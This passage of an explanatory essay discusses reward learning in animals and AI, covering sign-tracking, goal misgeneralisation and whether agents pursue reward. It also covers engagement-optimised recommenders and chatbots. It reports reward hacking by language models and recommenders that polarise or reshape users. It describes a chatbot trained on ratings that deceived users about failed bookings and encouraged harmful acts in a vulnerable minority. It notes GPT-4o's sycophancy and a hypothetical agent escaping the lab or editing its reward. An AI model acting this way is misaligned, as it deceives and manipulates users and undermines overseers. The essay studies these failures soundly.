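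A longer test could separate the two explanations, because a cue that was rewarding in itself would keep motivating choices. Rigoli reports that cues eventually stop doing so if no innate reward ever follows, which favours the out-of-date estimate explanation. But he argues that extinction may only hide the cue's value, since an extinguished response can return in a different chamber or after a delay. Nobody has yet established whether this also happens with cues that animals work for.

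He also cites a 1980 study by Rescorla, in which animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone had become an incentive independent of food. The chest world suggests a simpler explanation, which is that predictors further from the reward keep outdated values for longer, as the start did when the chest was emptied. An animal would therefore behave as Rescorla's did if it had linked the visual cue to the food itself but the tone only to a stored value.

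### Rats that run to the lever

Some animals are drawn to a predictor even when the reward is freely available. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) studied two lines of rats, bred over twenty generations to react either strongly or weakly to a new place. A lever appeared for eight seconds, and food then arrived in a tray elsewhere, whatever the rat did. Rats from the line that reacted strongly learned to run to the lever and handle it (sign-tracking), while rats from the other line learned to go to the tray and wait (goal-tracking). The two lines learned at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both.

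The rats could then poke their noses into a hole to bring the lever back briefly, without food. Both lines poked more than control rats, which had received the lever and food at unrelated times. The effect was larger in the sign-trackers, but each group had nine or ten rats and the difference barely reached statistical significance.

In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever over six sessions, as temporal-difference learning predicts. In goal-trackers it did not move, although they had also learned that the lever predicted food. Flagel and colleagues then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions and tested them without it in an eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the tray as reliably as rats that had never had the drug. An animal can apparently learn what a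 cue predicts without the dopamine signal, but it may need the signal to find the cue attractive.

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tested whether rats stay attracted to a cue after its reward is devalued. They trained 48 rats with a lever and a flashing light that came before a drop of sugar water, then paired sugar water with illness once for half of the rats. In a test without any sugar water, these rats visited the receptacle less than before but went to the lever just as much. Nearly all of this drop came from the rats that had originally preferred the receptacle.

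The rats seem to have pursued the lever for its own sake, but the label "sign tracker" is relative here. No rat in the experiment tracked the lever exclusively. Morrison and colleagues divided the rats at the median, so their "sign trackers" included some that other laboratories would have called goal-trackers.

Later results depend on the details of the procedure. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020), sign-trackers ignored devaluation after short training. After long training, they responded to devaluation by satiety but not by illness. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (2023), four or five pairings of the reward with illness, in the same place as the test, sharply reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. Sign-tracking therefore seems harder to reduce than goal-tracking, but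 strong enough devaluation does reduce it. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* adds that sign-tracking depends on the animal's bodily state and on the status of the reward, which would be odd if the animal had come to pursue the lever for its own sake.

Animals can also work for a cue that they don't approach. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) compared a lever with a tone as the cue. With the tone, all the rats went to the food tray, and those that had approached the lever worked as hard to hear the tone as those that hadn't. Sign-tracking may therefore be striking partly because a rat can go up to a lever and grab it. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review of alcohol use disorder, binge eating, gambling and internet gaming, reports that cues can drive people's behaviour after the outcome has lost its value, but not consistently across tasks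 or individuals.

### Can a learned value become part of the reward?

Rigoli describes an animal that plans using beliefs about what leads to what and a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. Food starts with a positive number and a light starts with 0. He argues that the value the light gains through conditioning later enters the reward function, so the animal plans to reach the light as an end in itself. He expects critics to object that a learned value is by definition not a reward, and calls that objection too strict.

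The answer affects what an agent does, because a planner adds up rewards. If an agent in the chest world copied the key's value of 10 into its own reward function, it would get more total reward by dropping the key and picking it up again forever than by opening the chest. The agent would then have made the same mistake as a designer who rewards a means as if it were the end.

An animal that had made this mistake should linger over the cue and neglect the food, but the sign-trackers in Morrison's experiment did not. During the last four days of training, the rats went to the receptacle within ten seconds of the lever's withdrawal on 97.1% of trials, and the two groups did not differ. This is only weak evidence against Rigoli, because the lever always withdrew before the sugar water came, so the rats never had to choose between them. A copied reward could also be too small to keep an animal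 from its food.

Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved to simplify decisions, since an animal that values a predictive light for its own sake doesn't have to consider what comes after it. But a planner can save just as much thinking without changing its reward function, by ending its search at the light and scoring it with a learned value. Simpler decisions are therefore no reason to prefer Rigoli's account.

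People can make almost anything rewarding by adopting it as a goal. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked participants to learn which of three keyboard keys went with each of six pictures. A correct answer earned a point in some blocks, and in others it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal for that trial. People learned from the images, but less well than from points, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block. Among 54 participants, learning got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four.

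In a second experiment, with 51 participants, every block had the same number of goal images, but in some blocks a simple rule defined them, such as all the filled shapes being goals. Participants learned better in those blocks. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory and then store a simplified rule for what counts as success, which they can apply without effort.

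That rule works like a reward function, and the participants acquired it within about an hour of practice at most. But the experimenters told them the rule, so it did not come from predicting anything. The participants may also have cared about the images only as a way of doing what they were asked. Rigoli himself makes this point about laboratory tasks in general, where people may follow the instructions to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter.

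In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides for a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) rejects the idea that acquired goals are rewards because it leads to a regress. To learn a new end, a learner needs a standard for telling whether it has learned the right one, but ends were supposed to supply that standard. Rigoli has a fair answer, because in his account the chain of ends starts from innate incentives such as food and pain.

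De Font-Reaulx also objects to the view that people ultimately want only innate reward signals. On that view, science and love would be mere means to producing the signals, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, roughly as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less has revised their estimate of its basic value without receiving any new reward.

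The ordinary temporal-difference rule still works under this proposal, as long as the signal matches the basic value of each step on average. If the signal is biased, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating, the estimates settle on the wrong values. The proposal is hard to test because it defines basic value as whatever the mind is trying to estimate. For example, a rat that works for a light after its food is spoiled could have mistaken beliefs about basic value, have an outdated estimate, or have come to value the light for its own sake.

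### More keys than chests

Part of this question is easier to answer for most artificial agents, because their reward function is separate code and Q-learning and actor-critic methods don't write learned values into it. A designer can build an agent that rewards itself from a learned model, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did, but ordinary training won't produce one by accident. Training can, however, produce a network that behaves in new situations as if a means to reward were the goal itself.

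The standard example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco and colleagues (2022). They rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, the trained agents gathered more keys than they could use. They could still navigate and collect objects competently, so researchers call this goal misgeneralisation rather than plain failure.

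While keys were scarce, every key was useful, so a policy of taking every key led to the same behaviour and reward as a policy of taking only as many as the chests required. The network learned whichever policy was easier for it. Collecting too many keys doesn't by itself show that the agent had come to value them as an end, since it would also collect too many if it overestimated how useful a spare key would be.

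Further learning would correct that kind of error. Suppose an agent has opened every chest and can either leave, which is worth 0, or fetch a spare key, which costs 1 and leads to nothing. It estimates that fetching the key is worth 9, as it would have been in training. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate changes like this:

| Spare keys fetched | Agent still learning | Agent with frozen weights |
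|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 4 | −0.38 | 9 |

The learning agent stops making the trip after four unrewarded attempts, but the frozen agent keeps making it because the missing reward doesn't change its weights. Developers usually freeze a network's weights before deploying it, so the network can't correct the errors it makes in use.

Even a learning agent can correct a wrong estimate only if it encounters the situation where the estimate is wrong, receives an accurate reward there, and survives the mistake. Its network must also be able to distinguish spare keys from useful ones. If both share the same weights, each wasted trip for a spare key will also lower the estimate for useful keys.

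### Old goals under new training

A mistaken goal can persist through much further training if that training does not involve it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze from an image of the maze. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each learned to find one object. Copies of them then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, which gave 108 agents in all.

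Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair. Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between objects, yet a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach first more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also still preferred features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. One would expect this from the temporal-difference table above, because the old object never appeared during the second stage, so the agent had no chance to go to it and find nothing there.

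When the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the new object's other feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. To explain such effects, Brown and Young model each agent with a few hidden numbers that training adjusts until the agent reliably pursues its current goal. In a simplified version, suppose an agent reliably goes to any object whose shape and colour scores add up to 2, and training changes the shape score three times as fast as the colour score.

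| Training | Cross | Ring | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 1.875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the second row, the ring keeps its whole score because the later training gives the agent no reason to change it. In the third, the cross already brings the total to 1.5, so only 0.5 is left to learn and red gets an eighth. The rabbit that already expected a puff of air after a tone learned little about the added light for much the same reason. Order also matters, since an agent trained on the red cross first and the blue cross second would have the scores for red and blue swapped.

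The experiment used toy mazes and one kind of network, and its objects were goals rather than steps towards them. It is still good evidence that an agent's latest reward function is a poor guide to what it will pursue in a new environment. Brown and Young point out that developers also train large language models in several stages, and cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which further training on a new objective led to unexpected and often worrying behaviour.

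### Is reward what an agent aims at?

The goals discussed so far have been objects in the world, such as a key. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether trained agents might pursue reward itself.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents mostly won't be reward optimisers, which it defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising litter and grasping it. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it still has no motive to press it, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning the earlier rewards.

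Alex Turner disputes the usual counterargument that training selects for reward and so must produce agents that want it. He argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their aim. He also notes that the theorems guaranteeing that an agent will find the highest-reward policy assume that it tries everything, which would soon destroy a real agent.

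The learning rule partly supports his argument, because in an actor-critic method reward enters the formula that adjusts the network but need never be an input to the network. His argument is weakest when a model can earn reward during training without doing the task. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, and otherwise uses a trick that fools the grader 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.603, so the average advantage is about 0.30 for the trick and −0.003 for honest work. Training will therefore make the trick more common, but this leaves open whether the model has come to want reward or has only learned one trick.

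Alex Turner later restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) focuses more on agents that plan. An untried plan has not earned any reward, so the agent has to judge it by its learned value function. Training pulls that function towards the reward, but the two can differ in new situations, which inventive plans create. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so bring their rewards into line with their values.

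This fits the rats in Parkinson's experiment, for which the cue kept its learned value after the food lost its value. It fits planning programs less well, because they aim at predicted reward within the range of their search and at learned value only beyond it. Byrnes is most clearly right about long plans, where nearly all of the score comes from learned value.

Byrnes is also the more pessimistic about correcting the agent's values. The reward updates the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or edit its own reward function. If training fits the values more closely to the reward, the agent learns to exploit every mistake in the reward. Stopping the training early leaves the agent with whatever values it has at that point. Byrnes says he has no solution to this problem.

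Other researchers reply that some agents do model reward and seek it, and that a model-free training rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose a network with memory chooses between two levers and receives its past choices and rewards as input. One lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rarely swap places. If the network initially assigns a 1% probability to a recent swap, each failure at its usual lever multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After four failures in a row, the odds are 256 to 99 in favour of a swap. A well-trained network will therefore change levers, even with its weights frozen, because it has learned to choose the lever more likely to give a reward.

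This shows that such agents are possible, and that we can't easily infer a trained agent's aims from its training rule. But producing such an agent takes special training. A network trained with only the left lever rewarded would have learned to press left, and would keep doing so after the reward moved to the right lever.

### Do language models pursue the grader's approval?

Language models have several features that make reward-seeking more plausible. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on a great deal of text about tests and examiners. They are then trained on many kinds of task that have little in common except that they are graded. Alex Turner named both features as complications, writing that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks and that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of starting from a trained language model.

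Byrnes expects agents to learn the wrong lesson from graders. A penalty for lying looks the same to an agent as a penalty for being caught lying, and he argues that the agent will end up trying to avoid being caught. He makes this argument mainly about future systems that work like the brain, and extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

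A language model can learn to get high scores without doing the task. Cheng and colleagues trained models that did this by answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", and others learned to repeat themselves in ways that a detector missed.

Both tricks meet half of Turner's definition, since they earned reward without completing the task. Neither shows that the models sought approval in general, because the weights were still changing and training could have produced and strengthened each new trick. A frozen copy of the model that wrote "Thank you" might well keep writing it for a different scorer that gave no reward for it, just as the rats kept pressing for pellets that would have made them feel sick.

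In a better test, the experimenter would freeze the model and tell it that the grader will mark a particular wrong answer as correct, while the user plainly asks for the right one. A model that had learned a fixed trick would keep using it, and a model that pursued the task itself would give the right answer. A model that pursued approval would give the wrong answer, and would adapt again if the experimenter described a different grader. A language model may follow a description of a grader simply because it reads like an instruction, so the experimenter would also have to run the test on the model from before reinforcement learning.

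## What does an agent learn when clicks are part of its reward?

An agent rewarded for clicks learns what predicts clicks, and it keeps seeking clicks after they no longer indicate that users are satisfied. The same is true of agents rewarded for likes, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's answers.

Platforms use signals such as clicks because they need something measurable to help them choose which posts to show. On a platform like Twitter (now X), people write about 400 million posts a day, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A broad aim such as keeping users entertained does not determine which post to show next, but clicks are at least easy to count and predict.

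### The error that never comes

Recall the two recommending agents, one rewarded for clicks and the other for satisfaction, which values clicks only because satisfaction has always followed them. Suppose each reward is 1 and readers always click on a certain kind of headline. Then the publisher keeps the headlines and lets the articles go bad, so readers still click but are never satisfied. With a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, the two agents get these errors:

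| Click after the change | Error, satisfaction agent | Value it gives a click afterwards | Error, click agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 0.06 | 0 |

The satisfaction agent's estimate fades by extinction, while the click agent has nothing to correct. The click agent might be able to tell which readers are unhappy, but this would change its behaviour only if unhappy readers clicked less.

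The click agent also keeps learning what leads to clicks. If plain headlines get clicked 30% of the time and headlines that withhold the main fact get clicked 60% of the time, it learns to prefer the second kind. It can also learn earlier predictors of clicks. Suppose an article gets no clicks but leaves the reader agitated, and an agitated reader clicks on 60% of the next ten visits instead of 30%. On average, showing that article loses the agent 0.3 clicks now and gains it 3 later. The reader's agitation has become a secondary reinforcer for the agent, as the key did in the chest world.

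Dissatisfaction affects the click agent's reward only if readers who feel cheated leave and stop clicking. An agent that takes later visits into account might learn from those lost clicks to keep its readers happy, depending on why people come back.

### Bait, good articles and compulsion

A recommender could follow one of three policies. The bait policy gets many clicks but disappoints people, so they soon leave. The good policy gets fewer clicks and satisfies people. The compulsive policy gets as many clicks as bait and brings people back, but makes them slightly worse off each time.

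If a reader returns after each visit with probability p, the expected number of visits is 1 + p + p² + …, which is 1/(1 − p).

| Policy | Clicks per visit | Chance of return | Satisfaction per visit | Expected visits | Total clicks | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Compulsive | 0.6 | 0.96 | −0.1 | 25 | 15 | −2.5 |

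An agent that counts only the current visit values bait and compulsion equally, and values each twice as much as the good policy. If the agent also counts future visits, discounting clicks by γ for each visit of delay, a policy with click rate c is worth c/(1 − γp).

| Discount factor | Bait | Good | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.14 | 2.07 | 4.41 |
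| 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 6.82 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 15.00 |

Rewarding clicks over months instead of minutes helps align the agent with its readers only if people return because they are satisfied. The good policy overtakes bait once the discount factor passes about 0.91. This is a fair argument for a long horizon, which would be enough to align the agent if these were the only two policies. But the compulsive policy beats the good one at every discount factor, and its lead grows from 2:1 to 2.5:1 as the horizon lengthens.

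If the designer adds satisfaction to the reward with a weight w, the good policy earns 6 + 4w in total and the compulsive one earns 15 − 2.5w. The good policy earns more only if w is above 9/6.5, or about 1.4. With w at 1, the agent still chooses the compulsive policy, which earns 12.5 rather than 10, even though the reward now includes the satisfaction the designer wants.

The safe weight depends on how likely readers are to return under the compulsive policy. If that chance were 0.98, w would have to be above 2.7, and at 0.99 it would have to be above 3.9. Each compulsive visit counts as a loss only when w is above 6, whatever the chance of return. The safe weight also depends on how accurately satisfaction is measured. If compulsive readers reported 0.1 per visit when their true satisfaction was −0.1, the original threshold of 1.4 would rise to 6. If they reported 0.2, the same as the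 well-served readers, no weight would be high enough.

### Do people return to things they would rather avoid?

The compulsive policy fails if people stay away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out when they would. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and hopes the host won't refill it. A host who goes by what the guest eats will refill it anyway.

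The model divides a user into an impulsive part, System 1, and a thoughtful part, System 2. After each post or video, System 1 carries on to the next with probability p, whatever System 2 thinks. System 2 stays interested after each item with probability q, and while interested, it gets an average value v from an item. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, knowing how a visit is likely to go.

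On average, System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. System 1 then carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each at a loss of W. This gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9, raising p changes a visit like this:

| p | Items per session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
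| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would give the user negative utility, so the user quits. A platform that measures only session length would see that number improve steadily and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with a utility of 0. The platform cannot detect the problem in advance from session length, because a 19-item session could also come from content that interested System 2 throughout and gave the user a utility of 19.

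In this model, more compelling content can make users better off, up to a point. If the average value of an item rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's utility peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. But a platform that maximises session length would extend sessions to about 30 items, where utility is again 0. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from how it infers what they want.

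The model also limits the compulsive policy, because System 2 would never keep returning for a total satisfaction of −2.5. Something else must bring people back, perhaps a temporary preference. Ainslie (2024) argues in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* that addictions draw on the same reward process as any other choice, but differ in that people prefer them only temporarily. One explanation is that people overvalue immediate rewards.

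Suppose someone divides every future gain or loss by one plus the number of hours until it comes. Opening an app at night brings a gain of 4 at once and a loss of 6 an hour later, from missed sleep. At the moment of opening the app, the person values the visit at 4 − 6/2 = 1. Ten hours earlier, the person values it at 4/11 − 6/12, or about −0.14. Every day, this person would decide in the morning not to open the app and then open it at night. The platform would record the visits but not the morning decisions against them.

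Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. These results are consistent with the compulsive policy, but they do not show that ranking by engagement causes the overuse.

### What audits of a real feed found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's engagement ranking on 806 users in February 2023. They reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order,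 without knowing which list each tweet came from.

Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted several kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it. The table shows how the tweets it selected differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
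| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so it was not bait in the sense of driving people away. People also liked the tweets it selected slightly better overall, which suggests the extra use wasn't plainly compulsive. Engagement and stated preference mostly agreed, except on politics, where the ranking selected angrier tweets that people wanted less.

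Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted to see, which reduced anger and hostility. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated preferences measure something different from clicks, but satisfying those preferences may not be good for a society.

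The audit covered a single moment for each participant, so it can't show whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility. The audit's participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that separates kinds of engagement. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. A language model labelled each post for the values it expressed, such as tradition, caring or ambition. The researchers then measured how well these values agreed with the ones users said they held, on a scale from −1 to 1.

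Posts from the accounts people followed agreed with their values (0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted disagreed slightly (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts agreed with their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies tended to go against theirs. Someone may reply to a post because it is wrong or offensive. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns that such posts get replies, and it shows them more often.

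They say nobody has yet tested this loop causally, and the evidence on individual replies is thin. The study had labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 replies. Still, the finding shows why it matters which clicks go into the reward, because an angry reply adds as much reward as a grateful one.

### When the agent changes the reader

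Neither audit shows that an algorithm changed what people want. This possibility worries researchers more than bad ranking does, because a click-rewarded agent can earn more reward by making its users easier to please. The main evidence that this happens comes from simulations.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which article a reader would click. Seeing a topic at the top of the page made simulated readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable readers.

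One experiment compared ordinary training with a method that trains twenty copies of the recommender at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Both used the same scoring rule, but the second method made the recommender accurate sooner and shifted readers' interests faster and further. A copy that happened to make its readers predictable scored well later, so the method kept it, even though no copy was learning to plan ahead.

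One might hope to prevent this by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the agent ignores its later effects on people. Krueger and colleagues tested this hope in a small game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, because it values only the immediate reward. Agents trained in competing copies often learned to cooperate. An ordinary Q-learning agent also did so in three runs out of five, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, which makes cooperation look better than it is on any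 single move. The same error could lead a recommender to influence its users in ways that bring later clicks, even if it doesn't plan ahead.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a Q-learning agent a reason to look ahead. The agent recommended thirty articles to each simulated user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned reward for clicks. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, an effect the researchers based on studies of real social media users. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

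The agent inferred a user's politics in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed the user, who was now more partisan, articles the user agreed with. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, including users it had not met in training. It did not use the strategy on centrists because it could not polarise them.

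A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the rate to the cap, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles would bring 16.5, or 17.3 in total. The gain seems to have been smaller in the actual simulation, since a simple rule that tried sources at random for ten steps and then kept to the most popular one did about as well as the agent. The agent still settled on polarising users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

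An agent that gets more clicks by changing its user differs from one that tampers with its own reward function. Its reward function still works exactly as the designer wrote it, and each click still earns the same reward. The agent changes the user, who is part of its environment, so protecting the reward function doesn't prevent this.

A third simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), compared recommenders with different time horizons. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove the preferences of a whole group of users towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser extent. When users saw random recommendations, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On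 a measure that penalised departures from this natural drift, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one.

All of these researchers built the influence on users into their simulations, so their results show that an agent can find and use such an influence if it exists, but not how strong it is in real people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The question matters in practice because companies including YouTube and Meta had already worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

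Rewarding satisfaction would not entirely prevent this. A reader whose tastes have narrowed may sincerely report being happy with a narrow feed. The satisfaction agent would then get exactly the reward it predicted, so it would have no error from which to learn that the reader used to want more. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever people's feedback trains a system, because changing what people want is one way to satisfy them.

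### Thumbs up for a chatbot

A chatbot has more ways to influence its users than a feed does, since it writes the content itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made highly rated responses more likely.

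The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

- When users described an urge to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rated encouragement highly, it encouraged them.
- When a tool for booking tickets failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, it left out the dangers.
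- When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The booking case resembles the example of the two agents. A false confirmation earns a thumbs-up because the user can't see the error message. The user finds out at the airport, after the conversation is over and the rating is in, so no prediction error reaches the chatbot.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged only the 2%. Such a small minority is enough because treating it differently still raises the average reward. Suppose each user gives 1 for the response they prefer and 0 for the other. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02, and giving each group what it prefers earns 1. The gain over sound advice for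 everyone is only 0.02, but no user's rating falls. A developer who watched average ratings would see a slight improvement.

Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harm, although it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When Williams and colleagues let the trained models reason in private before answering, the reasoning consisted mostly of excuses for whatever training had rewarded, with less sign of deliberate scheming. This suggests that much of what the models learned was a set of habits with justifications attached, which bears on whether they pursue approval for its own sake.

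The simulated users were easier to tell apart than real people would be, because the background information hinted that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Williams and colleagues also call the third setting's set-up unrealistic. The experiment used a small model that is now old, so it is best read as an early demonstration of what such training can do.

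OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in a deployed model, GPT-4o, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to it on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

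Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", meaning its main one, which had limited flattery. In this report's sense of "primary", the ratings were also part of the model's primary reward, because training maximised a weighted sum that included them.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, the candid answer earns 1.0 and the flattering one 0.96. At a weight of 0.6, the candid answer earns 1.1 and the flattering one 1.14. A designer can therefore raise the weight in several small steps without visible harm, then reverse the model's preference with one more.

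OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. A trial with a small number of users went well, but it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. When the same kind of signal is used to train a model and to judge it, the evaluation cannot reveal that the signal has gone wrong.

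In this case, a real company rewarded its model for users' approval, and the model flattered them. The case is weaker evidence that the reward caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. OpenAI also thinks the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

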